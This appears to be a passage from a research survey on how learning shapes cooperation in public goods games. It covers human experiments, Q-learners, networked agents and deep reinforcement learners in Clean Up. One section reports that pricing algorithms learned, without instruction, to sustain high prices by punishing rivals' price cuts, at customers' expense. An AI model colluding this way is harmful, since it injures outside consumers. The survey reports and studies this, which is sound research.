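Here m is r/N, the return per unit contributed, and is below 1. With the endowment set to 1, the numerator is the most a player can lose by contributing, and m(N − 1) is the most the player can gain from the others' contributions. In the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, influence is 33 per cent. With twelve players and the same return per unit, it is 12 per cent, because the player can gain more from the others but can lose no more by contributing.

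They tested the prediction on 216 people who played black-box games for 16 rounds. In groups of three with a return of 0.4 per unit, where influence was 43 per cent, contributions fell from 46 to 15 per cent. In groups of twelve, or with a return of 0.8, influence was only 11 or 12 per cent and contributions ended just above 50 per cent.

Leimar and McNamara's learning rule would not produce this effect of group size, because partners' choices only add noise to its updates. Learners using it would reduce their contributions at the same average rate in groups of three and groups of twelve. People may rely on rougher comparisons, such as whether their last change raised or lowered their earnings, and noise can easily make these misleading. The noise seems to slow people's learning without preventing it. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports that people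 learned to earn more even in groups of twelve, and even when their partners were computers playing at random.

In the 237 published games, with 17,940 participants, contributions also fell faster where players had more influence. Influence mattered less when players could see their groupmates' earnings, which always show that whoever gave less earned more. Burton-Chellew and West also examined ten games with a return above 1, where giving everything is best for both the player and the group. People began by giving 66 per cent on average in these games, whereas altruists who understood them would have given everything from the start. Contributions then rose more, or fell less, where players had more influence.

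However, the quantity in the influence formula, m(N − 1), is also the total benefit that one contributed unit brings to other people. Altruists who persist longer when giving does more good for its cost would therefore produce the same ranking of games as payoff learners. Burton-Chellew and West tested four versions of this altruistic explanation and several explanations based on fairness, and all fitted the data less well. The black-box results also support learning, since those players didn't know they were helping anyone.

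### The case for conditional cooperation

The main evidence for conditional cooperation comes from the strategy method, which Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr applied to the linear game in 2001. Subjects fill in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. Because the table covers every case, their answers don't depend on how much they expect the others to give. In Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk's 2018 review, which Hausladen and colleagues use as a benchmark, 61 per cent of subjects were conditional cooperators and 19 per cent were free riders. Some researchers who use the method estimate that only 4 to 10 per cent of players are confused. Kurzban and colleagues (2001) concluded from two experiments that aversion to inequality is an important part of how people play.

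Burton-Chellew and Guérin reply that a table may reflect a misunderstanding rather than a preference. In their survey, 53 per cent wrongly answered that the most profitable contribution depends on what others give, which is close to the usual share of conditional cooperators. That similarity proves little by itself, but 86 per cent of people who did not give the right answer had contributed when playing with computers before the main game, compared with 69 per cent of those who did.

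The dispute continues. Hausladen and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues challenged the confusion account in 2024. Another experiment varied the financial incentives. About a quarter of participants closely matched others' contributions, but only when doing so raised the group's total payoff, a pattern that confusion doesn't easily explain.

People's willingness to match others' contributions may also weaken as they play. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) argue in *The stability of conditional cooperation* that it does, and that changing beliefs about others therefore cannot fully explain the decline in contributions.

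Many researchers now think that both social preferences and payoff-based learning shape contributions, and Cotla and Petrie use both to explain contributions in a 2019 working paper. One simple way to combine them is to reward a reinforcement learner with its earnings minus Fehr and Schmidt's penalties for being ahead of or behind others. If the penalty for being ahead is large enough and the learner can see what others give, it can learn from immediate rewards to match generous partners and to give less among free riders. It would respond to its partners without anticipating how they respond to it. Learning from earnings alone might also produce this matching, as the title of *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* suggests.

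### Inferring intentions from play

Hausladen and colleagues tried to infer what players want rather than assume it. They applied inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would explain the observed behaviour, to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants. They first grouped players whose contributions followed similar paths, even if the turning points came in different rounds. They then modelled the players as Q-learners who observe their groupmates' average contribution and can switch between two hidden reward functions, one favouring cooperation and the other defection.

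In the ten-round games, this produced six groups. One consisted of persistent free riders and two of steady cooperators. Players in the fourth group gave almost everything until they abruptly stopped, which could happen at any point in the game. Those in the fifth cut back gradually and gave nothing near the end. The sixth group, the "Switchers", went back and forth between cooperating and defecting, often from one round to the next.

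Switchers made up 21.4 per cent of all participants and barely responded to their partners. The correlation between their contributions and their groupmates' was 0.14, compared with 0.41 for other players. Switchers were 41 per cent of players in seven-round games, 34 per cent in ten-round games, 10 per cent in twenty-round games and none in thirty-round games. The authors suggest that people try both approaches until they have enough experience to settle on one. This fits the learning account, although the games of different lengths came from different experiments. The authors also recommend patience with partners who stop giving, because a Switcher often starts again.

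The groups overlap considerably. They explain only 29.5 per cent of the variation in players' paths, and 27 per cent of players were closer to another group than to their own. Similar paths can also come from different motives, so the method can't fully separate a fair-minded player from a confused one. It also doesn't show which players look furthest ahead, because Hausladen and colleagues leave group-specific discount factors to future work.

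### What a player gains by anticipating others

When people decide how much to give, whether their partners respond matters more than why. A partner who matches contributions out of confusion is as useful as one who does so out of fairness, at least until the confusion wears off.

In the four-player game, an extra unit costs a player 0.6 and eventually returns 1.2 if all three partners match perfectly. The return drops to 0.4 if only two match and the third never responds, and to 0.13 if only one matches. Giving more pays only if all three partners match closely. If the 61 per cent of people whom the strategy method classifies as conditional cooperators all matched perfectly, a player would have three such partners in 23 per cent of randomly formed groups. But many match only partly. In one study that Hausladen and colleagues review, 39 per cent of people match roughly one for one, which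 lowers the figure to 6 per cent. So in most groups, a player who overlooks the matching and keeps the money loses nothing.

A player has a stronger reason to contribute if partners would respond to a disappointment by never giving again. Suppose all three partners give everything but would stop permanently if the player stopped. Giving everything costs the player 12 a round and maintains the 24 a round the player gets from the partners' contributions. In a game with no fixed end, giving is worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.5. An immediate-reward learner would ignore this future benefit and lose the partners' contributions.

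People under-provide the public good in either case. If contributions decline at the average rate, they end a ten-round game at about 27 per cent of the endowment.

Some players seem to anticipate how their partners will respond. Hausladen and colleagues compare the players who cut back gradually and stop near the end with farsighted free riders, who give early to keep others giving and stop once exploiting them becomes more profitable. Such foresight would raise contributions early in the game and lower them in the last rounds, when partners have little time left to respond. But slow learning from payoffs also produces a gradual decline, so a player's contributions alone may not show whether foresight or learning caused it.

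## Q-learners that remember the last round

Researchers can't easily tell from a person's contributions whether that person anticipated the others' reactions, but they can read a Q-learner's table of estimates to see what it has learned. Unlike Leimar and McNamara's investors, a Q-learner that remembers the last round and values the next one can discover how a partner reacts, and in some games it learns to cooperate as a result. But this ability doesn't guarantee cooperation, especially in groups, where several learners have to change their behaviour at about the same time.

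### How memory reveals a partner's reply

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied two Q-learners whose payoffs match a two-player linear public goods game. Each player has an endowment of 2 and contributes either all of it or nothing. With a multiplier of 1.8, each earns 3.6 if both contribute and 2 if neither does. If only one contributes, it earns 1.8 and its partner earns 3.8. A player therefore earns 0.2 more in the current round by keeping its endowment, whatever its partner does. Contributing corresponds to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and keeping corresponds to defection.

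The learner's state is the pair of actions from the last round. There are four pairs and two actions to choose from after each, so the table holds eight estimates. After every round, the usual Q-learning update moves one estimate toward the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. The next state includes the action the learner just took. If the partner reacts to that action, the reaction affects later rewards, and the discounted term includes their value in the action's estimate.

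Suppose the partner plays win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov. The partner repeats its last action after a high payoff (3.6 or 3.8) and switches after a low one (1.8 or 2). In this game, the partner therefore contributes if both players did the same thing last round and keeps if they did different things.

When both players follow this rule and the discount factor is 0.6, contributing in every round is worth 3.6/(1 − 0.6), or 9. A player that keeps its money once earns 3.8, then 2 while both players keep, and then 3.6 in every later round. The discounted value of these payoffs is 3.8 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.36 × 9, or 8.24. A Q-learner with accurate estimates therefore contributes, and would do so at any discount factor above 0.125. An immediate-reward learner keeps its money because 3.8 is more than 3.6.

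Win-stay, lose-shift is one of several rules that matter in this game:

| Last round | Always defect | Lose-shift | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kept | Keep | Contribute | Keep | Contribute |
| Both contributed | Keep | Keep | Contribute | Contribute |
| Only one contributed | Keep | Keep | Keep | Contribute never, keep always |

Two identical Q-learners can settle permanently on any of these rules except lose-shift. They can't settle on tit-for-tat either. If a tit-for-tat player contributes and its partner keeps, it retaliates, and two such players then take turns exploiting each other. Retaliating is worth about 7.6, but forgiving, which restores mutual contribution, is worth 9, so a Q-learner facing a tit-for-tat partner would learn to forgive.

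Memory and foresight make cooperation possible, but they do not rule out defection, because always defecting is stable at every discount factor. The outcome depends on the path that learning takes.

### From always defecting to cooperating

Bertrand and colleagues trace that path in self-play, where both players use and update the same table. They begin with two players who have just kept their money and whose estimates are higher for keeping in every state. In the simplest version the players never explore, so they always take the action with the higher estimate.

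Both learners keep at first, so they update only their estimate for keeping after both have kept. They earn 2 in every round, so this estimate approaches 2/(1 − 0.6), or 5. If their initial estimate for contributing in the same state is above 5, the estimate for keeping eventually drops below the one for contributing, and both learners contribute. Their initial estimate for contributing was too high, since contributing once to a partner who always keeps is worth only 4.8.

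The players have now reached lose-shift. They contribute after a round in which both kept, but still keep after a round in which both contributed, so their earnings alternate between 3.6 and 2. Their estimate for keeping after mutual contribution approaches 6.5, the value of this alternation. If their initial estimate for contributing in that state is above 6.5, the estimate for keeping eventually falls below it, and they switch to win-stay, lose-shift, contributing after mutual contribution as well. From then on they earn 3.6 every round, and the estimate for contributing rises towards 9.

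The number of rounds each stage takes is proportional to 1/α, so halving the learning rate α roughly doubles its length. Players also reach cooperation sooner when the multiplier is higher.

### What the proof depends on

If every initial estimate is zero, the estimate for keeping rises to 5 and the players never try contributing. The proof requires the initial estimate for contributing to be between 5 and 6.5 after mutual keeping, and between 6.5 and 9 after mutual contribution. In the examples that Bertrand and colleagues plot, breaking any of their conditions prevents win-stay, lose-shift from emerging.

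However, a learner can acquire suitable optimism from experience. Bertrand and colleagues suggest training it first on completely random play. A random partner contributes half the time, which leaves the learner with estimates of 7.25 for keeping and 7.05 for contributing in every state. It prefers to keep, but its estimates are far too high for a world where everyone keeps. The estimate of 7.05 for contributing after mutual keeping is above the range in the proof, yet updating with a learning rate of 0.1 still leads to win-stay, lose-shift, so the proof's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

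The team similarly prepared deep Q-learners, which replace the table with a neural network. The learners first played against a random agent and then against themselves, with exploration falling from 50 to 1 per cent. They reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 training steps.

Self-play is a stronger assumption. Without exploration, two players with the same table always act alike, so neither ever earns 3.8 or 1.8, and their path to cooperation doesn't depend on those payoffs. They would follow the same path with a discount factor of 0.1, even though a player who kept its money once would then come out ahead. They can therefore cooperate without either having learned that the other would respond to a defection.

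Exploration gives them a chance to learn this, because one player sometimes keeps while the other contributes. It also disturbs their estimates: with a learning rate of 0.1, a single update can move an estimate by up to 0.5 in this game. Bertrand and colleagues prove that when exploration and learning rates are low enough, the players still reach a cooperative strategy with high probability. Their proof allows this strategy to be either win-stay, lose-shift or lose-shift itself. Under lose-shift, the players contribute only every other round.

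In simulations with 100 runs for each combination of settings, lower exploration and learning rates made cooperation more likely. No run reached cooperation when players explored 20 per cent of the time. The authors' explanation is that win-stay, lose-shift is no longer stable at that rate, because frequent random moves make a partner's reactions less reliable. The limit they calculated is nearer 25 per cent, though, so disturbances during learning may also have contributed.

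When two players have separate tables, one will usually start contributing before the other, earn only 1.8, and lower its estimate for contributing. Even so, Bertrand and colleagues note that in a 2023 study by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn, learners without a shared table still cooperated most of the time. They moved between strategies but spent most of their time on win-stay, lose-shift. The 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues describes a similar result for two players, who cooperated most when they had a low learning rate and a high discount factor. Two learners can therefore apparently cooperate without self-play, although the proof depends on it.

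### A version for groups

Win-stay, lose-shift has a natural extension to the linear public goods game. Everyone contributes after a round in which all players acted alike, and everyone keeps after any other round. If one player withholds a unit while the rest contribute, it gains 1 − r/N immediately. In the next round nobody contributes, which costs each player r − 1 for every unit they would have given. Contributions then resume. A single deviation therefore doesn't pay if

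γ ≥ (1 − r/N)/(r − 1)

With two players, this is the condition Bertrand and colleagues derive. Players also gain nothing by contributing during the punishment round, because that costs money and delays the return to cooperation.

The formula gives these minimum discount factors:

| Players | r = 1.6 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 10 | Impossible | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 100 | Impossible | 0.98 | 0.49 |

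The usual laboratory game, with four players and a multiplier of 1.6, falls exactly on the boundary. A deviator gains 0.6 now and loses 0.6 in the next round, so the rule's punishment deters only a player who doesn't discount the future (a discount factor of 1). At a multiplier of 2, the gain drops to 0.5 and the loss rises to 1, which makes cooperation stable at a discount factor of 0.5.

At the lower return of 1.6, the threshold would fall to about 0.62 if everyone kept their money for two rounds after a deviation, but players would need to remember two rounds. Grim trigger needs only one round of memory and works from 0.5, but it recovers poorly from accidents. If each of four players departs from its rule by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, somebody does so about once every 25 rounds. Under grim trigger, the first accident ends cooperation until further accidents happen to restore it.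 Under the win-stay, lose-shift rule, the group normally loses one extra round of cooperation.

Even when the group rule is stable, separate learners may not find it. Suppose they all keep their money and each tries contributing in 1 per cent of rounds. Two players will contribute together once in 10,000 rounds on average, but four will do so only once in 100 million. Four copies with a shared table avoid this problem because they all switch at once. Without exploration, they would go through the same stages as two copies, even at a multiplier of 1.6, where a player would gain by deviating. To find the rule, separate learners need optimistic estimates, a lot of luck, or partners who respond even when not everyone contributes.

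### Experiments on lattices and hypergraphs

In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated 10,000 learners on a square grid. Each learner started a game with its four nearest neighbours, in which everyone contributed either 1 or nothing. Its state recorded only whether contributors or free riders were in the majority among those neighbours, or the two were tied. It learned from its payoff in the game it had started, with a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and 1 per cent exploration.

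Contributions survived among the Q-learners once the multiplier exceeded about 3.29, compared with about 4.59 when players tended to imitate neighbours with higher payoffs. Even at 3.29, the private loss from contributing is fairly small, because with five players each unit returns 0.66 to its contributor, a loss of 0.34. By the formula above, the group version of win-stay, lose-shift would be stable from a multiplier of about 1.73 at the same discount factor, so the Q-learners gave nothing over a wide range of multipliers at which a stable cooperative rule exists.

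The information available to the learners may explain part of the gap. If a player is surrounded by free riders and one of them starts contributing, the player's state stays the same because free riders are still in the majority, so it can't learn to reward that neighbour. The grid also connects each player to others who are responding to different neighbours, which weakens the response to any one contribution.

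Just above the threshold, most players free rode and contributors were scattered across the grid. Players contributed mainly when free riders were in the majority, which resembles lose-shift more than lasting cooperation. At a multiplier of 3.32, a player whose four neighbours all free ride loses 0.34 by contributing. If one neighbour contributes, the player earns 0.33 by contributing but would earn 0.66 by free riding. The paper argues that learners sometimes contribute because they have learned to avoid the worst surroundings, where nobody contributes. The learners' value estimates for the two actions remain close, with free riding ahead most of the time.

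As in the two-player games, a low learning rate and a high discount factor helped.

In another version, where players could opt out of the game for a fixed payment of 1, cooperation appeared at a multiplier r of about 2.02. A contributor in a game without free riders earns r − 1, which exceeds the payment for opting out once r passes 2. Opting out also limits free riding because it leaves free riders with nobody to exploit. The cooperation therefore doesn't necessarily reflect more reciprocity.

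In this version, when the multiplier was between about 2.13 and 2.50, contributions fell as it rose, and an intermediate discount factor produced the most cooperation, so more foresight did not always help. Players wavered between opting out and free riding, which made their neighbours' future rewards harder to predict.

Zheng and colleagues' review also describes learners on spatial hypergraphs, networks in which one link can join several players. As the return per contribution rose, cooperation jumped first from none to a moderate level, then to a high one. A chessboard-like arrangement of players helped the first jump but hindered the second.

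In most of the public goods studies in the review, a learner sees only its own last action. If its partners reciprocate, it can still learn that better rounds tend to follow a contribution. But it can't reciprocate itself, because it can't see what the others did. When every player has this limitation, nobody's strategy responds to anyone else's contributions, so there is no reciprocity for a learner to discover. A lack of cooperation in such a group may therefore come from the design of the state as much as from the learning method.

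### Networks, identities and movement

Learning how partners respond is useful only if an agent later meets the same partners or others who behave like them. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) tested this in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, using 32 deep Q-learners that played a pairwise prisoner's dilemma. Each agent had a discount factor of 0.99, played randomly chosen neighbours in a network, and saw only its current opponent's previous action.

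Agents defected more in denser networks. When more than about a fifth of all possible links existed in a randomly wired network, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. The paper suggests that an agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same strategy twice in a row, which has much the same effect as lowering its discount factor. In networks with a fixed number of links, agents defected more when the paths between them were shorter, perhaps because defection spread faster. The evidence for these patterns is stronger than the evidence for either explanation.

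Son and colleagues then let agents choose their opponents. When agents knew who the opponent was and saw one past action, less than 30 per cent of interactions ended in mutual cooperation. When they saw five or ten past actions, the figure was above 50 per cent. When agents did not know who the opponent was, the length of the history made no significant difference to the final level of cooperation.

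Knowing partners' identities helped defectors because each could learn to exploit the one partner it had chosen, while a cooperator attracted many partners and had to learn which of them to punish. Longer histories reduced the cooperators' disadvantage by letting agents respond to a partner's behaviour instead of its identity. The finding may not carry over to public goods, where a contributor usually can't withhold the benefit from one group member without withholding it from the rest.

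Learners can also lower a group's welfare without reducing how much of the good it produces. In Zhang and Zhao (2026), *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, 448 producers and 192 free riders moved around a ring of 64 locations. Producers always made the good at the same rate, and Q-learners decided only whether to stay or move to a neighbouring location. The learners saw how much of the good was available nearby and how crowded each place was.

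Producers who learned moved towards richer locations and clustered there. Compared with random movement, this raised the total benefit from the good only slightly, from 2,998 to 3,066, while the cost of crowding rose from 352 to 858. Total welfare fell by a fifth, from 2,199 to 1,759. When free riders also learned, at the same rate, further training lowered welfare from 1,977 after 200 episodes to 1,587 by episodes 1,400 to 1,600.

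The learners valued future rewards and observed their surroundings, but their rewards left out the crowding they imposed on others. Zhang and Zhao added a charge for this crowding during training. Welfare rose from 1,759 to 2,038 when only producers learned, and from 1,977 to 2,203 when everyone learned. Foresight lets a learner account for effects that eventually return to it, but gives it no reason to consider those that fall only on others.

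### Pricing algorithms and outsiders

Cooperation among learners can harm people outside the group. For competing sellers, high prices are much like a public good. A seller that keeps its price high gives up customers it could have won by undercutting its rivals, and those rivals benefit. If all the sellers keep their prices high, they earn more at their customers' expense.

Bertrand and colleagues wrote their proof with this problem in mind. They recount that their co-author Emilio Calvano and other economists found in simulations that Q-learners could sustain high prices by punishing price cuts and rewarding restraint. Timo Klein found similar behaviour when sellers took turns setting prices. The algorithms were not instructed to collude and had no way to make an agreement. They only needed to remember recent prices to base today's price on what rivals had done.

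In a 2024 study of German petrol stations, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that algorithmic pricing raised profit margins only where several competitors had adopted it. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, a station might have gained by adopting it alone. The result fits collusion between algorithms, but margins don't show how the algorithms would react to a price cut.

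Economists disagree about how often high prices in these simulations come from learned punishment. Q-learners without memory can also end up charging high prices, although they can't retaliate because they don't know what anyone did last round. In the two-action version that Bertrand and colleagues review, a memoryless learner never settles on a lasting preference for cooperation. At some exploration rates, however, its estimates for cooperating and defecting can stay equal, so that it does some of each. Bertrand and colleagues treat this partial cooperation as an artefact of leaving out memory. Calvano and co-authors put the wider question in the title of a 2023 paper, *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?*

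The distinction matters to a seller considering undercutting the others. If their algorithms have learned to punish, a price cut starts a price war and may not be profitable. If prices are high because the algorithms have learned poorly, a better learner could undercut them and keep the profit. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by forcing one algorithm to cut its price and watching how the others respond.

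Even with memory, two copies of a Q-learner that share a table can learn to cooperate without either having seen the other respond to a defection. Exploration exposes them to such responses, and learners playing win-stay, lose-shift then punish a defection for one round before returning to cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues proved this only for two actions and a shared table, and they leave richer pricing games to future work.

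## Deep reinforcement learners that must clean a shared river

Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners had only two actions, and a partner responded in the next round. In Clean Up, a game played on a small map, contributing takes many moves and the benefit comes later. Five agents earn points by eating apples in an orchard, but apples grow only while a river elsewhere on the map is fairly clean. While one agent is away cleaning the river, the others can eat the apples.

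The agents in Clean Up are deep neural networks that weigh rewards many steps ahead. Agents rewarded only for their own apples still leave the river dirty, which suggests that size and foresight are not enough to make learners anticipate one another. The changes that get them to clean mostly alter what they are rewarded for.

### The map and its incentives

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) trained some of the first agents in Clean Up. A later DeepMind study, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), compared artificial agents with people on a map of 23 by 16 squares. Each agent sees the part of the map around it and can move, turn, clean the river in front of it with a beam, or fine another agent. In the artificial agents'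 version, an apple is worth 1 point, a fine takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target, and cleaning earns nothing.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and on each step new pollution appears in the river with a probability of 0.5. If F is the polluted fraction of the river, the chance that an apple regrows is

chance of regrowth = 0.03 × (0.32 − F)/0.32

Apples regrow with a probability of 3 per cent per step when the river is clean, 1.5 per cent when 16 per cent of it is polluted, and not at all when 32 per cent or more is polluted. Training episodes start with a heavily polluted river and an empty orchard, so the agents earn nothing until one of them cleans the river.

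An agent that cleans the river has to wait for apples to regrow, walk back, and find some that the others haven't eaten. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per step, an apple 50 steps away is still worth 61 per cent as much as one eaten now, so the delay alone doesn't make cleaning worthless. But the agent takes 50 actions in the meantime, and it has to learn which action led to the apple.

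Researchers measure provision by counting polluted squares cleaned or steps spent cleaning, and the group's payoff by its total reward. The game is too complicated to calculate the best amount of cleaning, so they compare groups with one another.

The 2025 study's data on human players show how the incentives change with the number of cleaners. Hughes and colleagues counted anyone who cleaned for at least 76 steps in an episode as a cooperator. When all five players cooperated, each ate 372 apples on average, but a lone free rider among four cooperators ate 466. When nobody cooperated, each ate 110, while a lone cooperator ate 150. Cleaning therefore seems to get a player more apples when nobody else cleans and fewer when everyone else does. Partners who learned from their own rewards would tend to compensate by cleaning less as one player cleaned more. But the human players chose how much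 to clean, so other differences between groups could affect these averages.

The study's regressions also give a rough estimate of how many apples a player lost by cleaning. Within a group, each extra step of cleaning was associated with 0.97 fewer apples relative to the group's average. Across groups, each extra step per member was associated with 3.69 more apples per member. Together, these figures imply that a player who cleaned for one more step lost about 0.04 apples, too little to distinguish from zero, while each of the other four gained about 0.93. Relative to what partners gained, cleaners gave up far less than contributors do in the usual laboratory game, so people in Clean Up needed only a very small reciprocal response to make cleaning worthwhile.

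### What independent learners do

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues used an actor-critic method in which each agent learned independently with its own network. The agents were rewarded only for their own apples and penalized for fines, and they failed to reach a good outcome for the group.

Newer methods haven't changed this. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents in Clean Up with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy. They used *SocialJax*, a set of fast simulations for testing learners in social dilemmas. With individual rewards, the average return was zero in every run.

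In the *SocialJax* version, apples grow only if at least three agents clean. An agent that tries cleaning alone therefore gains nothing unless its partners respond, however far ahead it looks, so a failure to anticipate partners may not fully explain the lack of cleaning. Three agents could happen to clean at the same time while exploring, but once enough others are cleaning, each has a reason to return to the orchard.

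### Penalties for being ahead

Hughes and colleagues' solution in 2018 was to add Fehr and Schmidt's penalties for unequal outcomes to each agent's reward. Agents in Clean Up eat at different times, so the penalties compare running totals that fade over time. If rᵢ is agent i's own reward on this step and eᵢ its running total, the agent learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

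The α term penalises an agent for being behind, which the paper compares to envy, and the β term penalises it for being ahead, which the paper compares to guilt. The best results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05. With that β, an agent whose running total is 10 apples above everyone else's loses half a point each step.

In groups where all five agents had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of pollution and the group's return was high. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because the others then have more apples to eat. Envy did not help in Clean Up. It can motivate an agent to fine those who are ahead, but fining them doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

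The guilt penalty works because it comes early. When Hughes and colleagues delayed it, the benefit disappeared. The agents were supposed to learn from long-run rewards, but they relied instead on a penalty that arrived soon after they had eaten too much. The penalty also left them easy to exploit, because it worked only when most of the group had it.

Other researchers changed the reward in different ways. According to the 2025 study's review of this work, Tom Eccles and colleagues got agents to clean in 2019 by rewarding them for matching how "nice" their partners were, which builds reciprocity into the group. Jane Wang and colleagues let evolution set the agents' motives. Altruistic motives did not evolve when selection depended only on each agent's own reward, but could evolve when selection linked the success of group members. Selection on individual payoffs had also failed to produce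 generosity in Leimar and McNamara's investors.

Returns in Clean Up rise sharply when agents are given more concern for others. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues gave agents a target balance between their own reward and the average reward of the others, expressed as an angle from 0 degrees (selfish) to 90 (altruistic). The return was 0.02 at 0 degrees, 51 at 45 degrees, 1,060 at 67.5 degrees and 1,411 at 90. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also test such rewards in Clean Up.

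### Reputation among people and artificial agents

Until the 2025 study, researchers had not checked whether people play Clean Up the way the artificial agents do. Hughes and colleagues recruited 120 people in London and split them into 24 groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in which its members could identify one another and seven in which they were anonymous. Half of the groups played the anonymous episodes first. Players earned more money for higher scores.

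In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and each player saw only their own bar.

The researchers also trained 120 artificial agents for each condition. Each agent had its own network and learned from 100 million steps of play, in groups of five that were redrawn at random for every episode. Each network received information about how much the agents in view had recently cleaned, with heavy noise added in the anonymous condition. The agents stopped learning before the final tests.

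| Average per episode | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Group's points | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Territoriality score | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

When people were identifiable, they cleaned 18 per cent more and their group earned 25 per cent more points. Among agents, the increases were 41 and 78 per cent. People's episodes were twice as long and had different settings for apples and pollution, so their totals aren't comparable with the agents'.

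People in the identifiable condition could both tell one another apart and see how much everyone had cleaned, so the experiment changed two things at once. They may have cleaned more to protect their reputations, or they may have been conditional cooperators who could now see others' contributions and match them. A questionnaire gives some support to reputation. On a seven-point scale, people's concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were anonymous. Hughes and colleagues don't claim that reputation must be the cause, only that earlier models, such as the one based on inequity aversion, don't predict the effect, because those agents react to rewards regardless of who receives them.

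The study also reports that both people and agents shared the work by taking turns rather than dividing the river into territories. The turn-taking score is 0 if one member makes every trip to the river and 1 if the other four all go between each member's trips. Five members going in random order with equal chances would average about 0.59. Agents scored 0.75, well above that, but people scored 0.62, only slightly above it. Identifiable people did take turns significantly more than anonymous ones, and groups that took turns more earned more. In the study's statistical model, turn-taking accounts for 47 per cent of agents' gain from being identifiable and 29 per cent of people's. That analysis can't rule out effects of other differences between groups that took turns more and groups that took turns less.

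Hughes and colleagues suggest that rotation is easier to learn than territory. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, pollution soon builds up and apples become scarce unless another agent goes to clean the river. An agent that learns to go then is compensating for the cleaner's departure, but here compensating helps the group because it keeps someone at the river.

### Anticipating others or keeping up with them

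The artificial agents care about reputation because of one extra term in their reward:

reputation reward = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's record of recent cleaning and c̄ is the average record in its group. Each step of cleaning adds 1 to the record, which otherwise fades by 3 per cent a step. α is between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so falling behind the average is penalised about 15 times as heavily as being ahead of it.

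The term is never positive, and it is zero when nobody cleans, so it encourages agents to keep up with the group but does not reward contributing itself. The difference between α and β pushes cleaning upwards. If nobody has cleaned recently and one agent cleans for a single step, its record rises to 1 and the average to 0.2. The cleaner then loses about 0.14 points for being ahead, while each of the others loses about 0.54 for being behind.

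Agents who are behind then have a strong reason to clean. One step of cleaning immediately cuts their loss by about 2.2 points. The record fades slowly, so if the agent remains behind, the total discounted reduction is about 54 points, compared with 1 point for eating an apple. Trained agents still get most of their reward from apples, because they lose little once everyone cleans about equally. Hughes and colleagues describe the term as a nudge that helps the group discover cleaning.

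The term therefore creates a reciprocal response, so an agent with enough foresight could clean in order to get others to clean. The agents have memory and a high discount factor, so they could in principle learn to do this within an episode. They have little chance of influencing what a particular partner learns, because their partners change every episode and come from a pool of 120.

The study doesn't show whether the agents anticipate these reactions, and the reputation term alone may explain their cleaning. Researchers could test this by training an agent with the same term among partners that clean on a fixed schedule, whatever it does. If the agent cleaned just as much, its cleaning would not depend on anticipating reactions. Opponent shaping, unlike the reputation term, doesn't change the agent's own reward.

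### Deep learners on a grid

A simpler public goods game makes it easier to separate the effects of reward and anticipation. *MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) placed 40,000 agents on a square grid. Each agent belonged to five overlapping groups of five and contributed either 1 unit to every group or nothing. It observed its own current action, the number of contributors among itself and its four neighbours, and the share of contributors on the whole grid. The discount factor was 0.99.

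Contributing changes an agent's immediate payoff by r − 5, where r is the multiplier, so it lowers that payoff when r is below 5 and raises it when r is above 5. The researchers trained agents with PPO and with multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), which adds a critic that sees the entire grid during training. With both methods, agents almost always ended up contributing nothing when r was below 5 and nearly everything when it was above 5. When r was exactly 5, an average of 42.5 per cent of agents contributed under MAPPO.

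A learner that valued only immediate rewards would have the same threshold. In a single group of five with this discount factor, the group version of win-stay, lose-shift would be stable from a multiplier of about 1.67. Overlapping groups make such a rule harder to sustain, but the deep learners showed no sign of learning it at the multipliers Yang and colleagues tested, which ranged from 3 to 5. The critic made the results more consistent between runs but did not change the threshold. Simple Q-learners in the same experiments contributed at lower multipliers, but no more than 60 per cent of them contributed, even at a multiplier of 6.

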